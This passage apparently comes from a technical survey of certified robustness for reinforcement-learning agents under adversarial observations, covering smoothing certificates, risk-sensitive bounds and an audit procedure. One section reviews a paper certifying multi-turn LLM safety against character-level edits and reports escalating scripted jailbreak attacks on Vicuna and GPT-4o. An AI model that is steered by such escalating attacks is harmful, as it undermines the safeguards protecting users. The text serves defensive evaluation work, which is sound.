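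The Pong certificate covers only the 50 test episodes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every possible start. If those episodes were independent draws, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 5.8 percent of starts lead to an episode with an uncertified action. The certificate also does not show whether the actions are good. An agent that ignores its observations would have a certification rate of 1.000 on every game, so the rate is informative only alongside the score.

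For continuous actions, relaxation can bound how far the action moves but cannot show that it stays the same. Turning that bound into a guaranteed return requires knowing how the system amplifies small errors in the action. The total-variation bound doesn't require this, but it is far too loose to certify a return.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify actions by *randomised smoothing*, which averages a network's output over Gaussian noise added to its input. Let $\tilde Q(s,a)$ be the average of $Q(s+\Delta,a)$ over noise $\Delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and rescale it so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1. If $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up, the choice cannot change while the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most

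$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_1)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With rescaled values of 0.7 and 0.5 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 0.026. More noise raises the factor $\sigma$ but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task.

This radius cannot be compared directly with a per-pixel budget. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length $84/255\approx0.33$, more than twelve times the radius in the example.

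### Certificates for the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly, so individual actions may change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. The adversary has a budget $B$ for the whole episode and may divide it as it likes:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}\le B,$$

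where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. This is a limit on energy, the quantity that H-infinity control charges for. If the smoothed agent achieves some result with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it achieves it with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

For $p=0.95$, the guarantee is 0.87 at $B/\sigma=0.5$, 0.74 at 1, 0.36 at 2 and 0.09 at 3.

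#### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the usual proof

The formula comes from image classification, where the attacker adds one fixed perturbation. With the smoothing noise, the clean and attacked inputs have round distributions that differ only in their centres, which lie at most $B$ apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, identifies the event that loses the most probability from the first distribution to the second. This event is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift, and its probability gives the formula.

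Within an episode, the adversary can observe the noise at one step before it chooses the next perturbation. Suppose it leaves the first reading alone and shifts the second by $B$ only if the first noise value was positive. This shifts only part of the joint distribution of the two readings, so the result is not a shifted copy of the clean distribution and the half-space argument does not apply.

Kumar and colleagues first show that randomising does not help the adversary, because a random attack is a mixture of deterministic ones, at least one of which does as much damage as the mixture. They then consider an attack that spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first reading, and prove that no adaptive attack can push the probability below the level this one reaches in the worst environment. This attack only shifts a Gaussian, so the usual formula applies again.

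Backward induction shows that saving budget for later does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the adversary spends $b$ now and keeps $\sqrt{B^2-b^2}$. By the formula, its later attacks can do no more harm than shifting one additional Gaussian variable by the remaining amount. The present and future shifts are at right angles, so their combined length is $B$ whatever $b$ is.

#### What the return certificate is worth

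To certify an average score, the designer runs the smoothed agent for many episodes without an attack, estimates the probability of exceeding each score, allows for sampling error, and applies the formula to the results. With 10,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points. On CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the certified average for some attack budgets was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack.

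The certificates did not carry over to a full game of Pong, probably because the theorem has to allow for an environment in which one early observation determines the entire outcome, and a longer game puts more points at stake. The bound is tight in that Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy that attain it, but Pong may be much less harsh than that environment. The smoothed agents did far better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

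An episode budget also covers much less than the usual SA-MDP budget. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in each of 100 frames requires $B\approx3.3$. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 to pixels with values from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore suits attacks that are rare or very faint.

Wu and colleagues limit each step to a length of $\varepsilon$ instead, which over $H$ steps allows a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Their simplest bound says that the smoothed agent's average return falls by at most

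$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min}),$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For a game that the agent wins 90 percent of the time, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H=100$ and $\sigma=0.2$, this guarantees a win rate of 50 percent. The formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 78 percent for the same total budget, and it allows the adversary to adapt, whereas the argument behind the simpler bound treats the perturbations as a fixed list.

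Wu and colleagues also give a tighter bound on percentiles of the return, and a search that follows the different actions an attack could cause. The search branches as it would for uncertified SA-DQN actions, but it uses the certified radii to skip branches that require a larger perturbation than the adversary is allowed. Among the nine training methods they tested, RADIAL had the strongest certificates on Freeway.

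### Lower bounds for a risk-averse designer

An average can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended return certificates to the exponential utility

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta G}\big],\qquad \theta<0,$$

where $G$ is the return. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\theta$.) If $G$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, the average is 0.9 and the utility at $\theta=-0.6$ is 0.87. A more negative $\theta$ gives bad outcomes more weight. The risk-sensitive control problem from which James and colleagues derived the minimax game uses the same kind of exponential.

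Let $p$ be the distribution of unattacked runs of a smoothed agent, and $q$ the distribution under attack. The set of distributions that an adversary can produce is awkward to search, so Li and colleagues replace it with a larger, convex set: every $q$ whose divergence $D_\phi(q\|p)=\mathbb E_p[\phi(q/p)]$ is at most $\varepsilon'$. The function $\phi$ is convex with $\phi(1)=0$, and the choice of $\phi$ determines how one measures the difference. Their theorem is

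$$\min_{D_\phi(q\|p)\le\varepsilon'}-\mathbb E_q\big[e^{\theta G}\big]=\max_{\xi>0,\;\eta}\ \xi\Big(\eta-\mathbb E_p\Big[\phi^*\Big(\eta+\varepsilon'+\frac{e^{\theta G}}{\xi}\Big)\Big]\Big),$$

with $\phi^*(x)=\max_{y>0}(xy-\phi(y))$. If the optimal value is $v$, the guaranteed utility is $\frac1\theta\log(-v)$.

The left side ranges over infinitely many distributions, while the right side has only two unknown numbers and an average over *unattacked* runs. Any choice of $\xi$ and $\eta$ gives a valid lower bound, so optimising them poorly loosens the certificate but does not invalidate it. Li and colleagues choose the two numbers using a small sample, estimate the average on a larger one, and add a margin for 99 percent confidence.

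Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. For the two kinds of budget in their experiments, this assumption is unnecessary, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already covers adaptive attacks with a limited total Euclidean length, and a limit on the sum of absolute changes implies the same limit on length. But Li and colleagues state their framework for all $l_p$ norms with finite $p$. For $p$ above 2, an attack spread over many steps can have a greater Euclidean length than any attack on the first step alone, and the assumption would then leave real attacks uncovered.

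The size of the budget matters more. When the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, they measure the difference between $p$ and $q$ by total variation, with

$$\varepsilon'=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

In the lunar-landing task, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the budgets $\varepsilon$ ranged up to 1. The formula gives 0.68 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.95 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, which means that at 0.2 the adversary may replace 95 percent of the distribution of runs. Over most of the tested range, the bound can therefore guarantee little more than the worst possible return.

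Li and colleagues also varied the risk aversion used in *training*. In lunar landing, the certified bounds generally rose as $\theta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from a model of machine maintenance in which a repair costs 2, or 5 after the machine has reached its worst condition. Risk-averse agents repair earlier, so an error in the observed wear is less likely to make them skip a needed repair. But an agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs. Risk-averse training helped most at large budgets. Because the bounds are loose there, part of that advantage may come from higher worst returns rather than resistance to false observations.

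### From observations to conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) applies SA-MDP ideas to language models. The agent is the language model, and the state is a numerical summary of the dialogue so far. The adversary may change a limited number of characters in each user message, usually five, though one of the paper's examples of a permitted edit, deleting the word "detailed", takes nine. The aim is to certify the probability that the conversation stays safe for $k$ turns.

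This adversary changes the true state, because the altered message becomes part of the dialogue. The model still observes the conversation exactly as it is, so this is not an observation adversary in the sense of an SA-MDP. It is closer to the adversary of Pinto and colleagues, which pushes the robot.

If each turn stays safe with probability at least $p$, whatever the safe state and the permitted message, then $k$ turns all stay safe with probability at least $p^k$. For $p=0.95$ and ten turns, this bound is 0.60. Liu and colleagues try to improve on it with *safety persistence*. Let $q$ ($\beta$ in the paper) be the lowest probability that a turn is safe *and* keeps at least a given share of the state's distance from the unsafe region. They prove a bound of $q^k$ and call it an improvement when $q>p$.

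By these definitions, $q$ can never exceed $p$, because every turn that is safe and keeps its distance is a safe turn. In the experiment with LLaMA-2, $q$ was 0.79 and $p$ was 0.78 only because $q$ was an average over sampled states and messages, which can exceed a worst case. The confidence interval around $q$ covers sampling error in that average, but not the difference between the average and the worst case.

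The paper also groups conversations into clusters and certifies each cluster separately. This can help if conversations rarely move between clusters, but not if the adversary can steer a conversation into the weakest cluster and keep it there. The reported bounds for five turns, which combine both ideas, range from 0.28 for Vicuna to 0.55 for GPT-4o. For ten turns, the bounds for these two models are 0.08 and 0.32. In five-turn trials with scripted attacks that began with harmless questions and escalated, Vicuna stayed safe 46 percent of the time and GPT-4o 78 percent. The certificate doesn't cover these attacks, because they rewrite whole messages, so the trials cannot confirm it.

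Zhang and colleagues used the three-state example to prove that in some SA-MDPs randomising helps and no memoryless policy is best from every state. Kaplowitz and colleagues showed that adding memory does not restore an optimum in that example either. In other SA-MDPs, a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, for instance whenever the adversary can only swap states that share a best action. Liu and colleagues' summary of the theory, that optimal policies "must be history-dependent or randomized", is therefore stronger than what Zhang and colleagues proved.

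A model that refuses every request has a static guardrail that no rewording gets past. The paper's conclusion that static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness therefore does not follow from its summary.

### An audit procedure

For most trained agents, a certificate covers only part of the threat, and the rest of the evidence comes from attacks. An auditor can make that evidence much more reliable by proceeding in this order:

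1. Fix $B(s)$, the starting states and the number of episodes before testing.
2. Train a fresh adversary against each agent.
3. Report the lowest reward over all attacks, including no attack, for the agent that is the median of several training runs.
4. Repeat the test with errors outside $B(s)$.
5. Check whether misleading gradients made the attacks fail.

The perturbation set should be based on the sensors and the attacker, since an auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can always find one that the agent survives. Testing only one error size can also be misleading about which sensor matters most. When Chen and colleagues added a constant error to one coordinate of Hopper at a time, an error of 0.2 reduced the reward most when applied to the torso's height, from 3,548 to 2,169. An error of 0.4 did the most damage when applied to the torso's angular velocity.

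Testing an agent against a newly trained adversary matters because an off-the-shelf attack may miss that agent's particular weakness. On HalfCheetah with an attack budget of 0.15, Chen and colleagues' ATLA agent lost 24 of its 346 points of discounted return under a critic-guided attack and 172 under PA-AD, which learns to attack the specific agent being tested.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained each DDPG agent 11 times and reported the one with the median reward under its strongest attack, which protects against reporting one lucky training run. A buyer of one particular agent also needs that agent's own result.

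Testing outside the budget shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. These are the largest losses of discounted return that Chen and colleagues found under four attacks:

| Agent | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA penalty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 1.2 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 151.7 |
| Walker2d, SA penalty | 1.0 | 23.0 | 50.3 | 128.9 |

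An auditor who stopped at 0.05 would have rated all three about equally. Other kinds of change, such as brightness for a camera, belong in this step too.

A gradient-based attack can miss a nearby harmful observation if its gradients point in useless directions. The cause may be the agent's network or the attacker's critic. Zhang and colleagues attacked a standard pendulum-balancing agent using a critic trained without a penalty on sharp changes in value, and the agent kept its perfect score of 1,000. When they added the penalty, which distinguishes the Robust Sarsa attack, the score fell to 92. On Humanoid, the critic without the penalty lowered the standard agent's score more, so an auditor should try both.

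A gradient attack is suspect if it does less damage than random noise, or if a search without gradients succeeds where it failed. An auditor should also give the attack more steps. Zhang and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 50 against SA-DQN, and the scores barely changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because more steps don't help a search that follows useless directions.

In Pong, a defence that had improved scores under attack failed a stronger test. Behzadan and Munir trained agents on attacked frames in 2017, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to −5. Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent this way, attacking half of the frames, and tested it with a ten-step gradient attack limited to perturbations of 1/255. The agent scored 10.1 without the attack and −21 with it. On the episodes they checked, no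 attack within that limit can reduce their certified SA-DQN agent's score to −21.
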